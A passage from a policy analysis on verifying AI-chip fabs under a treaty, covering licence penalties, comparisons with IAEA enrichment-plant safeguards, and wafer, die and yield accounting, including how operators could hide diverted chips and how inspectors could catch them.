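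The notice period for withdrawing a licence has to fit the production cycle. An accelerator takes 20 to 23 weeks to make. If a regulator withdrew a fab's licence with 120 days' notice (about 17 weeks), some wafers that had entered production legally would still be unfinished when the licence ended. The licence should specify whether the fab may finish them and, if not, who takes custody of them.

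If companies needed a licence before building a fab, regulators could ask for a design that is easy to inspect, with few exits, space for cameras and a separate area for covered chips. These features would be much harder to add to a working cleanroom. The IAEA publishes guidelines for designing nuclear facilities that are easy to inspect, which Scher and colleagues cite as a way to reduce the cost of compliance.

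Governments can also secure compliance by attaching conditions to subsidies. SK hynix's *Amendment No. 2 to Form F-1* (2026), a prospectus for investors, says that companies taking American chip subsidies may not materially expand their capacity in China and other countries of concern for ten years. SK hynix may receive up to $458 million in grants and $570 million in loans under these conditions for a packaging plant in Indiana. Because a company can avoid the conditions by declining the money, subsidies could supplement a licence but not replace it.

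### Whether anyone would withdraw a licence

The obvious objection is that no government would dare to close a fab that the world economy needs. Accelerators took only about a tenth of TSMC's leading-edge capacity in 2025, so closing a fab over hidden accelerators would also cut off phone, laptop and networking companies that had done nothing wrong. It would leave as many as 250,000 unfinished wafers inside a very large fab. The company knows this, and if it believes the regulator would never close the fab, the threat won't deter it.

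The American experience partly supports the objection. The United States withdrew the open-ended permissions, but it issued annual licences before those permissions expired, and TSMC said that its licence ensured uninterrupted operations. Washington was much firmer about expansion, and held back the Dalian equipment even though a $45 billion investment in New York was at stake. So a threat to stop a fab from expanding looks credible, at least from a government that controls the equipment. Carrying it out can still hurt that government's own interests. *US chip strategy can't succeed without South Korea* (Lee, 2026) argues that American policy risks burdening the companies whose investment and cooperation Washington needs.

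A licence could let a regulator impose penalties short of closing a fab. The following scale of penalties is an illustration, and no proposal contains it.

| Penalty | What the fab can still make | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shorter licence, more inspections | Everything | Costs the company little |
| No new equipment or expansion | Everything, at its present capacity | Takes months or years to hurt |
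| Lower quota for one product | Everything else, and some of that product | Needs a reliable count |
| Inspectors seal one product's mask set | Every other design | Fails if the fab has a hidden duplicate |
| Halt to all covered chips | Phone, laptop and networking chips | Fails if the fab can disguise accelerators |
| Withdrawal of the whole licence | Nothing | Governments may not dare |

Sealing a mask set is attractive because it stops one design and leaves the rest of the fab running. However, it may punish the wrong company. If other customers are waiting for capacity, the foundry can sell them the wafers and lose little, while the chip's designer has nothing to sell. This is fair if the designer arranged the cheating, but if the foundry did, a fine or a freeze on new equipment would be a more suitable penalty.

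A limited penalty can still deter diversion. Suppose a company diverts 1,000 wafers and has a one-in-five chance of being caught. Even if it keeps the chips, it comes out behind on average if it loses more than 5,000 wafers of equal value when caught. The four big American designers together used about 345,000 of TSMC's leading-edge wafers in 2025, so suspending their production for a little over five days would withhold 5,000 wafers, and a government could plausibly impose a suspension of that length.

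If a state is behind the diversion and wants the chips for a secret AI project, it might value a hidden wafer at 20 times an ordinary one. The penalty would then have to exceed 100,000 wafers, or about three and a half months of the same production. The state might also not care about lost sales at all. For such cases, the MIRI draft proposes penalties on the country, starting with economic sanctions and visa bans. If those fail, the coalition would act to disrupt the AI project.

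## How inspectors check uranium enrichment plants

Penalties for diverting wafers work only if someone notices the diversion. Nobody has yet tried to detect diversion in a fab, but inspectors have worked on a similar problem at uranium enrichment plants since the early 1980s. These plants make fuel for reactors, but they could make material for a bomb if their pipes were rearranged.

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope (a form of the element with a particular mass) that reactors and bombs need. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which is slightly heavier. Most power reactors use fuel with up to about 5% uranium-235, and the IAEA calls uranium highly enriched at 20% or more. To enrich uranium, a plant converts it into a gas, uranium hexafluoride, and spins it in centrifuges, which push the uranium-238 outwards. One centrifuge separates the two isotopes only slightly,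 so operators pipe many together into a cascade. Cylinders of feed go in, and cylinders of enriched product and depleted waste, called tails, come out.

### Significant quantities and deadlines

Inspectors can't account for every gram, so the IAEA decides in advance how large a loss they must be able to detect, and how soon. The IAEA safeguards glossary defines a significant quantity as roughly the amount of material that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacture. The deadline, or timeliness goal, depends on how long a state with everything else ready would need to turn the material into metal weapon parts.

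| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make weapon parts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Highly enriched uranium metal | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
| Highly enriched uranium oxide or other pure compound | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1–3 weeks |
| Uranium below 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

*Use of Mailbox Approach, Video Surveillance, and Short-Notice Random Inspections* (Boyer, Gordon and Jo, 2006) gives two goals for inspectors at centrifuge plants. They should have a 50% chance of detecting the loss of 75 kg of uranium-235 in low-enriched uranium within a year. At 5% enrichment, that is 1,500 kg of uranium. For highly enriched uranium, they should detect the production of 25 kg within a month, with "high confidence".

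### The routine checks

Under the usual type of safeguards agreement, a government must send the IAEA preliminary design information as soon as it decides to build an enrichment plant. The IAEA's *International Safeguards in the Design of Enrichment Plants*, a 2019 guide for designers and operators, explains that inspectors may visit before the builders pour any concrete. Later they walk through the plant with the building plans, looking for pipes, valves and withdrawal points missing from the plans. They also assess how much the plant could produce, because an operator could use unexplained spare capacity to cheat.

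Once the plant is running, the operator keeps accounts for each "material balance area", a part of the site where it can measure everything that enters, leaves or stays. Storage might be one area and the centrifuges another. Inspectors check separately that the total uranium and the uranium-235 balance. If they checked only the total, an operator could replace enriched uranium with the same weight of natural uranium and the accounts would still balance.

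The IAEA aims to have every cylinder available for checking and to verify a random selection of at least 20% of the flow. Inspectors usually weigh cylinders on the operator's scales, because those are the most accurate on site, and test the scales with weights they keep under seal. A correct weight doesn't prove the cylinder holds the right material, so they also measure its gamma rays with portable detectors and send some samples to a laboratory. Quick measurements on many cylinders will reveal one that is empty or half full. Detecting an operator who removes a little from each cylinder takes laboratory analysis, which is slower and more expensive, so inspectors do less of it.

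The operator takes a full inventory once a year, and the inspectors verify it. Stopping the centrifuges for this would cost too much, so the operator may swap the cylinders in use for ones that inspectors have already checked, or the inspectors may rely on the sensors that weigh connected cylinders. Some uranium is always stuck to the inside of the pipes, where it is hard to measure.

Seals and cameras preserve the results between visits. If a verified cylinder still has an intact seal, inspectors don't need to measure it again. Cameras watch the places where the operator connects and disconnects cylinders.

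Instruments on the pipes can continuously check how enriched the uranium gas is. *Enrichment Measurement with the On-Line Enrichment Monitor (OLEM)* describes a device that counts the gamma rays that uranium-235 emits, then uses the gas's pressure and temperature to calculate the isotope's concentration. The monitor sits outside the centrifuge halls, so technicians can maintain it without going in. The IAEA first installed one in 2016, at Natanz in Iran. However, uranium deposits on the pipe wall emit the same gamma rays as the gas, so readings become less certain over time. PNNL's *Next-Generation Monitor Combats Nuclear Threats* (2026) describes the American laboratory's successor to OLEM, which measures gas and deposits separately. Its developers were still testing the prototype in January.

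### When the books don't balance

After the annual inventory, the operator calculates the material unaccounted for (MUF), which is the difference between what the books predict and what is there:

MUF = (opening inventory + receipts − shipments and other removals) − closing inventory

Suppose a plant starts the year with 400 kg of uranium-235, receives 13,300 kg and ships 13,200 kg. Its books should then show 500 kg. If the measured inventory is 480 kg, the material unaccounted for (MUF) is 20 kg.

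Whether 20 kg is alarming depends on the kind of plant. A power reactor is an item facility, where the uranium stays inside fuel assemblies that staff can count. Its MUF should be zero, and anything else means a mistake or a missing item. An enrichment plant is a bulk facility, where the operator can split, mix and transform the material. Small errors in weighing and sampling add up, so inspectors expect some MUF. The IAEA expects a standard error of about 0.2% when an enrichment plant closes its balance, a figure based on operating experience from the 1970s.

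Boyer and colleagues' example plant takes in about 13,300 kg of uranium-235 a year, a figure calculated from the enrichment levels they give. A standard error of 0.2% is about 27 kg, so 20 kg of material unaccounted for (MUF) is unremarkable, while the loss of a significant quantity, 75 kg, would be nearly three times the standard error and would probably stand out. At a plant eight times as large, the standard error would be more than 200 kg, and a 75 kg loss could go unnoticed. Inspectors therefore can't rely on the overall balance at the largest plants. They also follow the MUF over several years, because errors that are always in the same direction suggest a faulty instrument or a theft.

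### The Hexapartite project and the gap it left

Inspectors can't rule out secret production of highly enriched uranium inside the centrifuge halls just by measuring the cylinders that enter and leave the plant. But the halls contain the technology that plant owners most want to protect. In PNNL's *Hexapartite Safeguards for Enrichment Plants*, a former safeguards official recalls that inspectors asked to enter the Dutch plant at Almelo and were refused.

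The Hexapartite Safeguards Project set out in November 1980 to decide how inspectors should check centrifuge enrichment plants. Its members were six countries with centrifuge technology (the United States, Japan, Australia, Britain, Germany and the Netherlands), plus the IAEA and the European inspectorate, Euratom. After about two and a half years they chose "limited-frequency unannounced access", according to Menzel, in *Safeguards Approach for Gas Centrifuge Type Enrichment Plants*. Operators agreed to let inspectors into the centrifuge halls within two hours of a request. At a small or moderate-sized plant, the project expected 4 to 12 such visits a year, in addition to 12 to 15 routine visits to the rest of the site.

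Two hours is presumably too little time to rebuild a cascade and remove the evidence. Inspectors compare the piping with the drawings, measure the enrichment of gas in the pipes and sometimes take samples. Since 1996 they have also collected environmental samples, which can reveal enrichment above the declared level.

However, the project didn't deal with undeclared feed. An operator could connect extra cylinders of natural uranium, make ordinary low-enriched uranium from them and take the product away without recording any of it, and the official books would still balance. According to Boyer and colleagues, the IAEA didn't seriously address this problem until April 2005. Before then, it visited some plants 17 to 21 times a year with no specific means of detecting such production.

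Boyer and colleagues proposed to close the gap with "mailbox" declarations. Each day the operator would enter its cylinder movements in a tamper-resistant computer, without knowing whether inspectors were about to arrive. Inspectors would come at random times and compare the entries with the cylinders connected to the pipes. An operator that secretly used a fifth of the example plant's capacity would need 19 days to produce a significant quantity, and could choose them from the 351 days a year when it didn't expect the annual inspection. With *r* random visits, the chance that at least one falls on a cheating day is 1 − (1 − 19/351)^*r*, which is just above 50% for thirteen visits.

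The operator must also hold cylinders on site long enough for inspectors to find them. Boyer and colleagues calculated a holding time of 32 days with six random inspections a year, and 14 days with 14 inspections.

France's very large Georges Besse II plant has since replaced much of this with continuous data. Vial, Ganzorig and colleagues (2021), in *The New Verification Approach Based on Continuous Collection and Analysis*, explain that the operator's systems send the inspectors' server the weight of every connected cylinder every ten minutes. An undeclared feed cylinder would get lighter as it emptied, and the material flows would no longer balance. The operator limits how often it sends the data to avoid revealing centrifuge performance, and a one-way link stops malicious code from reaching the plant. The IAEA no longer needs monthly inspections there or makes the operator hold cylinders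 for them, and it has cut its inspection effort by 60%, while Euratom has kept its effort the same.

This favourable account comes from officials of the bodies that run the system, after only a few months of full use. But the method looks well suited to a fab, where software already logs each lot of wafers at every step. The data come from the operator, so inspectors still make unannounced visits to confirm that the data are genuine. The same limit would apply in a fab.

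### Three ways to cheat, in a plant and in a fab

The IAEA guide lists three things that inspectors at an enrichment plant must detect. Each has a counterpart in a licensed fab.

| At an enrichment plant | Main nuclear check | In a fab |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Removing declared uranium | Weighing, sampling and the annual balance | Removing dies from declared wafers |
| Enriching above the declared level | Enrichment monitors and access to the halls | Making a forbidden type of chip on declared wafers |
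| Processing undeclared feed | Random visits and continuous weighing | Running undeclared wafers |

An operator that removes declared uranium has to hide the loss. It can exaggerate its waste, fill a cylinder with something else, or keep the theft smaller than the measurement error. A fab could similarly report working dies as failures and send them to a secret packaging line instead of the scrapyard.

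Diversion is probably more dangerous in a fab than in an enrichment plant. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Can nuclear fuel production in Iran and elsewhere be safeguarded against diversion* points out that uranium plants in normal operation don't handle weapon-usable material, so the risk from diversion is indirect. Whoever takes low-enriched uranium must still enrich it further somewhere else. A fab making accelerators for permitted customers already makes what a cheat wants, and the stolen dies need only memory and packaging.

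Inspectors at an enrichment plant weigh the cylinders and also measure the isotopes, because weight alone wouldn't show whether the operator had enriched uranium above the declared level. An operator can do this by changing how the centrifuges connect or by passing the same uranium through them again. Similarly, a fab can make different chips from those it declared by using another mask set, which a wafer count wouldn't reveal.

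Undeclared wafers would be easier to obtain than undeclared uranium. In most countries, uranium comes under full safeguards once it is pure enough to enrich, so to cheat, an operator needs a secret source of uranium and a way to hide it in the plant. Blank wafers are ordinary industrial goods, and no international body keeps accounts of them.

A secret batch would spend a long time in the fab. If it took 11 weeks, or 77 days, the formula used by Boyer and colleagues would give a 63% chance that at least one of four random visits happened while it was there. Recognising the batch would be much harder. At an enrichment plant, an undeclared cylinder has to occupy a feed station, where a camera can see it. A very large fab has about 10,000 carriers of unfinished wafers, and one containing undeclared wafers looks like all the others. Inspectors would have to read the identity of many carriers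 and check each against a record that the fab couldn't alter after the inspectors arrived.

### Where the comparison breaks down

The biggest difference between inspecting enrichment plants and chip fabs is what inspectors can measure. A laboratory can measure a sample's uranium-235 content without relying on its owner's account. A phone processor and an accelerator made on the same process contain much the same materials, and the important difference is how their transistors connect. An inspector can examine a die's size and layout, but has to interpret them. The closest equivalent to an enrichment monitor would be a device that identifies the design on each passing wafer, and its operators would need a reference for every product the fab makes. TSMC makes thousands of products, whereas an enrichment plant makes one substance at a handful of concentrations.

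Wafers are easier to account for than uranium because they are separate objects, so a missing wafer can't be explained by an inaccurate scale. Fabs also already identify their lots, whereas Vial and colleagues noted in 2021 that uranium cylinders still had no unique identifiers. Accounting is harder after a wafer is cut. Inspectors can still count every die, but they also have to know whether the "failed" ones really failed.

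Chips also lose value faster than uranium. Uranium-235 decays so slowly that a stock hidden today would be just as useful in fifty years, but an AI chip has a short working life and is outdated even before that ends. A small diversion of chips that inspectors missed ten years ago would hardly matter now, but they have less time to catch a recent one. With a one-year detection deadline, as for low-enriched uranium, a state could use stolen chips for much of their working lives before anyone noticed.

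Production times may be a better basis for deadlines. By Epoch AI's estimates, turning a finished wafer into working accelerators takes 9 to 12 weeks, so monthly checks on finished wafers would usually reveal a loss before anyone could use the chips. Finished accelerators need only servers and a data centre, so inspectors would have to check them more often or keep them under seal.

Choosing a significant quantity is harder. Physics sets a rough minimum amount of uranium for a bomb, but there is no comparable minimum number of chips for a dangerous AI system. The number depends on how good the chips are, how efficiently the software uses them and what the parties fear. The MIRI draft's reporting threshold for clusters, 16 H100s, would be far too low, because inspectors couldn't reasonably treat 17 missing chips like a bomb's worth of missing uranium. The parties would have to negotiate a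 number and revise it as AI systems changed.

### The dispute over an "IAEA for AI"

The comparison with nuclear inspection became prominent in May 2023, when OpenAI head Sam Altman described the IAEA to the US Senate as a precedent for regulating technology (Röhrlich, *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*). UN Secretary-General António Guterres also backed the idea of a similar agency. Afina and Lewis replied in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023) that the two fields are very different.

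AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* gives more specific objections. People can copy technical knowledge and trained models indefinitely, while nuclear technology depends on scarce raw materials found only in certain places. Companies also have a commercial reason to make their models widely available. A state's first nuclear weapon changes its strategic position abruptly, whereas the strategic value of AI increases gradually.

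These are good reasons to doubt that an agency could account for AI models the way the IAEA accounts for uranium. They apply less to fab monitoring, because nobody can copy a die by downloading it. Some sceptics accept this distinction. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) called AI and nuclear technology more different than alike, but noted that both need finite physical inputs and that few actors control the computing power for advanced AI. A policy brief from the Peace Research Center Prague likewise describes data and algorithms as elusive and computing power as the most tangible thing to govern.

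AI Frontiers also questions whether advanced chips will remain a constraint if training ever larger models stops producing rapid breakthroughs. That hasn't happened so far, but the same objection would apply if dangerous systems came to need less computing power, as Koopmanschap and Barten expect.

Baker is more optimistic, arguing that with enough preparation, the difficulties of checking rules on AI chips would be no worse than those that nuclear treaties have overcome. He also found that the strongest nuclear inspection systems all developed from weaker ones. The Hexapartite approach fits that pattern, though the IAEA took 22 years to seriously address undeclared feed. An AI agreement might not have that long, so its negotiators should work through every way to cheat before they decide what inspectors may see.

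Even excellent inspections may not settle a dispute between states. In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, Brundage supports such an agency and thinks the comparison between uranium and computing power is better than many people believe. Yet he observes that hardly anyone doubted the IAEA's main conclusions about Iran, and other countries bombed Iran anyway. A fab inspectorate would face the same problem.

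Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, takes no side on whether the world should have an IAEA for AI. She instead examines 24 of the agency's tools one at a time, asking of each how technically complex an AI version would be, whether it would need international cooperation, who would want it and how soon it could start. She discusses three in detail:

- An open-source database gets a high rating. The IAEA's own system gathers news, scientific papers and company announcements twice a day for analysts to review, and independent researchers could build one for AI without anyone's permission.
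- Voluntary reporting gets a medium rating, because AI companies already publish some information about their models but would have to agree to publish more.
- Physical inventory listings get a low rating. The AI version would be a confidential list of all the hardware in a data centre, and no body exists that could demand one.

Inventories are rated low more because the authority to conduct them is missing than because counting is difficult. A fab licence would provide that authority. The rating also applies to data centres, not fabs. Krawec's ranking is therefore a better guide to what researchers could do now than to what a treaty should contain. The database could cover chip factories from the start, since the trade press already reports TSMC's monthly output by process. Inspectors would later need such figures to compare with the fab's declarations, much as the IAEA compares states'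 reports with its inspectors' findings and information from other sources.

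## Accounting for wafers and dies

Inspectors can count a fab's wafers, and the dies on each wafer, but they can't see which dies work.

To show how many chips an operator could hide at each stage, this section uses an imaginary fab that starts 50,000 wafers a month, 10,000 of them for accelerators. Each accelerator wafer holds 60 large dies and half of those work, so the fab makes 300,000 good accelerator dies a month. For simplicity, the die figures assume that every accelerator wafer survives to the test stage. The fab's size is realistic, since SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimates that SMIC, China's leading foundry, could process 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and below by the end of 2025 and 60,000 in 2026.

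### The wafer balance

Over any period, the wafers a fab already had plus those it started must equal those it shipped, scrapped or still has:

opening inventory + wafer starts = wafers shipped + wafers scrapped + closing inventory

If each wafer spends two and a half months in production, the imaginary fab has about 125,000 in progress. Suppose it begins a month with that many, starts 50,000 more, ships 49,000 and scraps 500. It should end the month with 125,500. If inspectors find only 125,000, then 500 wafers are missing, or 20 full carriers. Somebody has either made a mistake in the records or removed the wafers. If they are accelerator wafers, they hold 15,000 good dies.

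An operator who wants to take 500 wafers every month therefore has to falsify an entry. The operator can keep listing the stolen wafers in the closing inventory, but the discrepancy grows every month. After one month, 20 of the 5,000 carriers on the books don't exist, and inspectors who ask to see 100 random carriers have a 33% chance of asking for at least one of them. After six months, 120 carriers don't exist and the chance is 91%. Scher and Thiergart include inventory audits of this kind in their description of fab inspections.

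Recording the wafers as scrap is safer for the operator, because nobody expects to see scrapped wafers again. The operator could also leave the 500 wafers out of the declared starts. The balance would then close, and inspectors would need evidence from outside the accounts, such as records of blank wafer deliveries, to detect the omission.

### Test wafers, engineering lots and rework

Fabs also process many wafers that no customer will receive, such as test wafers that engineers run to check how a machine is performing. A Reddit user found a test wafer in a dumpster near TSMC's Nanjing fab, according to PhoneArena's *TSMC tossing silicon wafers in garbage cans near fabs*. It carried dummy circuitry for testing lithography machines, so nobody could have cut useful chips from it, but wafers can evidently leave a fab in the trash.

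A fab can strip and polish a test wafer and use it again, so the same blank may appear in the records several times. This makes purchases of blanks hard to compare with production. To solve this, inspectors could require a permanent number on every blank that enters the fab, including those meant for tests.

Engineering lots, which a fab runs to try out a new design or a process change, are more of a worry because some of their dies usually work. A fab could account for all 500 stolen wafers by falsely claiming they were used in twenty engineering lots of 25. A licence could require the fab to declare the purpose of each engineering lot before starting it, and to count any working accelerator dies as output.

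Rework affects machine records more than wafer counts. If a pattern in the resist is misaligned, the fab can wash off the resist and expose the wafer again before etching. The lithography machine then logs more exposures than the declared wafers needed. An operator running 500 undeclared wafers could claim that the extra exposures were rework. Since 500 wafers are 1% of the fab's monthly starts, overstating the rework rate by about one percentage point would account for their exposures.

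Unfinished wafers are the largest entry in the account, and their usefulness to a thief depends on how close they are to completion. A wafer that needs only a few more days of processing is worth nearly as much as a finished one, while a wafer with transistors but no wiring is useless without another fab that can complete it. Inspectors should therefore record each lot's stage of processing as well as the number of wafers it contains.

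Slow production makes this stock larger. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* cites JP Morgan estimates that Huawei's Ascend accelerators take about eight months to go from wafer start to packaged chip at SMIC, compared with about three months for similar processes at TSMC. Epoch AI's estimate for leading accelerators made at TSMC is closer to five months. At 10,000 accelerator wafers a month, a production cycle five months longer leaves another 50,000 wafers' worth of chips unfinished at any time.

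### The die balance

After testing, the account switches from wafers to dies:

good dies = wafers tested × dies per wafer × yield

opening stock + good dies = dies sent to packaging + dies lost or destroyed + closing stock

The number of dies per wafer is easy to check, because inspectors could count the dies on one finished wafer. They could also estimate it with a standard approximation, used in *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End Co-Design of Neural Network Processors* (2026), that divides the wafer's area by the die's area and subtracts an allowance for incomplete dies around the edge. For a wafer of diameter *d* and a die of area *A*, the estimate is π(*d*/2)²/*A* − π*d*/√(2*A*). An 800 mm² die on a 300 mm wafer gives 64, a little more than the imaginary fab's 60.

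Yield is the entry inspectors can't check by looking. If the imaginary fab has a yield of 50% but reports 48%, it declares 288,000 good dies a month and keeps 12,000 undeclared. Every wafer is still accounted for, and both balances close. Stealing 500 wafers would gain the operator only slightly more dies and leave far more evidence.

This affects how to write a production limit, such as the annual one in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. A cap of 3.6 million dies a year would exactly match the imaginary fab's output, but the fab could exceed it by 144,000 dies by understating its yield by two percentage points. A cap on accelerator wafers would be much easier to verify, but the fab could legally make 70% more chips by raising its yield from 50% to 85%.

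Inspectors also need to check the opening stock when monitoring begins. Huawei's production projections for 2025 and 2026 included dies already in inventory, according to IEEE ComSoc. A company that hid 100,000 good dies before the first inspection would have a reserve that never entered the accounts. Declaring 100,000 dies that didn't exist would also help the company, because it could later steal real ones to match the false total.

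More dies are lost in packaging. *Chiplet Actuary*, a 2022 cost model for chips, estimates the overall yield of a single-die chip by multiplying its wafer, die, packaging and test yields. According to the paper, simple multiplication doesn't work for packages with several dies, because their production is more complicated. With two dies per accelerator and 90% surviving packaging, the imaginary fab's 300,000 dies become 135,000 accelerators. An operator who reported 88% would hide another 3,000 accelerators a month. These would be more useful than loose dies because they would already have their memory attached. The 90% figure is plausible, since New Kerala's *TSMC Unveils 2nm Roadmap and Advanced Packaging Breakthroughs at Symposium* mentions a reported yield of about 90% for EMIB-T, one of Intel's advanced packaging methods.

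### Estimating yield from defects

Inspectors might hope to calculate the true yield from the number of defects a process leaves on its wafers. The simplest method, the Poisson model, assumes that fatal defects land at random and independently of one another. *Statistical Yield Modeling for IC Manufacture* derives it by treating a chip as a very large number *n* of components, each with a very small probability *p* of being faulty. They all work with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is almost the same as exp(−*np*). Since *np* is the average number of faults per chip, it equals the die's area times the defect density:

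yield = exp(−area × defect density)

An 8 cm² die has an average of 0.696 defects at a density of 0.087 defects per cm², which gives a yield of 49.9%. At 0.082 defects per cm², the yield is 51.9%. A 300 mm wafer has an area of about 707 cm², so this two-point difference comes from three or four defects per wafer. To detect that difference from defect density, inspectors would have to know the density to within about 6%.

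They would also need the right model. *Statistical Yield Modeling for IC Manufacture* calls the Poisson prediction badly pessimistic for large chips. *Yield Models* gives the reason: defect densities vary from chip to chip, wafer to wafer and lot to lot, and defects tend to cluster. If three defects land on the same die, they spoil one die instead of three. The usual correction is the negative binomial model:

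yield = (1 + area × defect density ÷ *c*)^−*c*

The number *c* describes the clustering. A small *c* means strong clustering, and a very large *c* brings back the Poisson result. For the same 8 cm² die, the models give these yields:

| Model | Yield at 0.087 defects per cm² | Yield at 0.082 defects per cm² |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Poisson, no clustering | 49.9% | 51.9% |
| Negative binomial, *c* = 5 | 52.1% | 54.0% |
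| Negative binomial, *c* = 3 | 53.5% | 55.3% |
| Negative binomial, *c* = 2 | 55.0% | 56.7% |

So even if inspectors knew the defect density exactly, their choice of model could change their yield estimate by five percentage points, or about 31,000 dies a month, which is much more than the operator in the example is hiding.

*Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End Co-Design of Neural Network Processors* draws the defect density and the clustering number from ranges and reports a spread of possible outputs. For a 28 nm process, it uses 0.03 to 0.05 defects per cm² and a clustering number from 2 to 5. An 8 cm² die would then have a yield between 68% and 80%, and 10,000 wafers could contain from about 408,000 to 478,000 good dies. These ranges are for an old, well-understood process, and inspectors would probably know less about a new one.

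### What published yields can and can't settle

Outside estimates of yield are no more precise. *Huawei to ship 700,000 Ascend AI chips in 2025 despite yield challenges* (TechNode, 2025) relays a Mizuho Securities estimate of around 30% for the Ascend 910C. *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC's Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%* (Wccftech) reports that the bank expected 30% for SMIC's AI chips by the end of 2025. *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026* (Tom's Hardware) cites a Bloomberg figure of roughly 20% for the largest dies of Cambricon, another Chinese designer.

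It isn't always clear what these percentages measure. The 910C contains two dies, so 30% might be the yield of single dies or of finished packages. If 30% were the chance that two untested dies both worked, each die would have a yield of about 55%.

Die size matters just as much. Epoch AI notes that Huawei shrank its dies from about 665 mm² in the 910C to about 400 mm² in the Ascend 950, with two dies in each chip, probably to improve yield. Under the Poisson model, a defect density that gives a 30% yield for the larger die gives 48% for the smaller. New Kerala also mentions a yield in the mid-50s for Samsung's 2 nm process but doesn't give the die size. If that figure came from a 1 cm² phone chip, an 8 cm² accelerator made on the same process would have a yield of less than 1% under the Poisson model, or about 5% with a clustering number of 3.

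Real yields also change. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC discloses N2 defect density* describes company charts in which defect density falls as production grows, at different speeds for different processes. TechNode's *TSMC boosts 2nm test chip yield by 6%* (2024) bases the reported improvement on an online post by someone who claimed to work at TSMC and whose account later disappeared, so it deserves little weight. But a change of two points would not be surprising on a new process. An operator could exploit this by reporting real improvements late. If the imaginary fab's yield rose by two points and the operator waited three months to report it, the operator would gain 36,000 undeclared dies, and the declared yield would still rise believably.

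The fab doesn't face this uncertainty, because it tests 600,000 accelerator dies a month and has a result for each one. Microchip Technology, which makes much simpler chips, marks wafer containers with the number of good dies on each numbered wafer. Inspectors can therefore get a precise yield figure, but only from the company they are checking. They can count wafers by checking them against a reliable list, but to count good dies they also need honest test results and proof that the dies the fab reported as failures really failed.

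### Checking the rejects

When the imaginary fab understates its yield by two percentage points, it declares 312,000 failed dies a month, and 12,000 of those work. If the working dies are still among the rejects, inspectors can quite easily find some by testing a random sample. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which proposes adding security processors to AI chips, gives the formula for catching compromised chips this way. If inspectors test a fraction *p* of the dies and *n* of them are suspicious, the chance of picking at least one suspicious die is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If inspectors test one reject in 2,000, or about 156 dies a month, they have a more than 99% chance of picking at least one of the 12,000 working dies.

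The operator would therefore take the good dies out before the inspectors arrived. The reject pile would then be 12,000 dies short unless the operator replaced them, perhaps with broken dies from an undeclared lot. So inspectors have to count the rejects as well as sample them, and seal them soon after testing.

One working die among the rejects wouldn't prove cheating, though, because chipmakers reject dies for missing a specification, and some of those dies can still compute. Designers often sell large chips with a few faulty sections switched off, so "good" depends partly on what the customer will accept. A state building a secret data centre might accept chips that no commercial buyer would. At a 20% yield, the imaginary fab would reject 480,000 accelerator dies a month. If one in twenty was good enough for such a state, it could collect 24,000 a month without anyone falsifying a test.

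Quality rules can also send working dies to scrap. The car industry has a guideline, Document Center's *AEC-Q002 Guidelines for Statistical Yield Analysis*, for finding and removing abnormal lots. DigiKey's *Automotive Grade Transistors and Discretes* describes how one manufacturer applies it by scrapping the whole lot if its yield on retest falls below the history of the last six or more lots. An accelerator lot of 25 wafers with a 35% yield would still contain 525 working dies. Inspectors should count these dies as good until they see them destroyed.

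Some chip plants already account for their rejects in this much detail. UTAC, a packaging company, adds bumps (tiny metal contacts) to wafers for security chips at a site in Singapore. UTAC's *Public Site Security Target* (2025), which it prepared for certification by France's cybersecurity agency, describes "zero balancing", in which staff account for every working and defective device at each production step. TSMC reports that ten of its fabs had a related site certification from Germany's information security office by February 2024. According to TSMC's *Information Security*, its certifications cover masks, wafer production, storage, shipment and scrap.

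These systems exist to protect customers' chips from outsiders and dishonest employees. UTAC's list of threats includes staff who collude with thieves, but not a management that wants to steal. A licence could rely on the same records, but inspectors would have to hold copies that the company couldn't alter.

As another safeguard, Baker suggests keeping chips that are due for destruction in storage until they are obsolete. This would suit rejected dies, which are small. The imaginary fab's 312,000 declared rejects contain about a fifth of a cubic metre of silicon, so several years' worth would fit in a small sealed room.

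If the designer isn't involved in the cheating, it can also make stolen dies useless. Chip designers have long worried about "overbuilding", in which a manufacturer makes more chips than the designer ordered. *ICtoken* (2024) proposes registering each chip to its owner and using hardware metering, which keeps a chip from working until the designer unlocks it. This would protect a designer such as Nvidia from a dishonest foundry, but it wouldn't help if the designer or its government wanted the extra chips.

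### When a discrepancy should raise an alarm

Inspectors will never agree exactly with the fab about yield, so they need a threshold for how large a discrepancy to investigate. Lowering it catches more diversion but produces more false alarms. The IAEA aims for a 90% chance of detection with a 5% rate of false alarms, according to *Cerium ruthenium low-energy antineutrino measurements for safeguarding military naval reactors* (2021). *A Neutrino Detector Design for Safeguarding Small Modular Reactors* (2023) sets the same targets for its detector. The 90% target is stricter than the 50% goal that Boyer and colleagues give for losses of low-enriched uranium.

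Suppose inspectors can estimate the imaginary fab's yield with a standard error of two percentage points, or 12,000 dies a month. To keep false alarms to 5%, they would have to ignore any gap smaller than about 20,000 dies. An operator hiding 12,000 would then set off the alarm in only about a quarter of months. The chance of detection within one month would reach 90% only if the operator hid about 35,000. To detect 12,000 with the same reliability, inspectors would need a standard error of no more than about 0.7 points.

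Inspectors could achieve this by testing some wafers themselves. If the yields of individual accelerator wafers had a standard deviation of ten percentage points, a random sample of about 215 would be enough, which is a manageable 2% or so of the month's accelerator wafers. This assumes that the inspectors choose the wafers and can trust the testing machine, and establishing that trust will be difficult.

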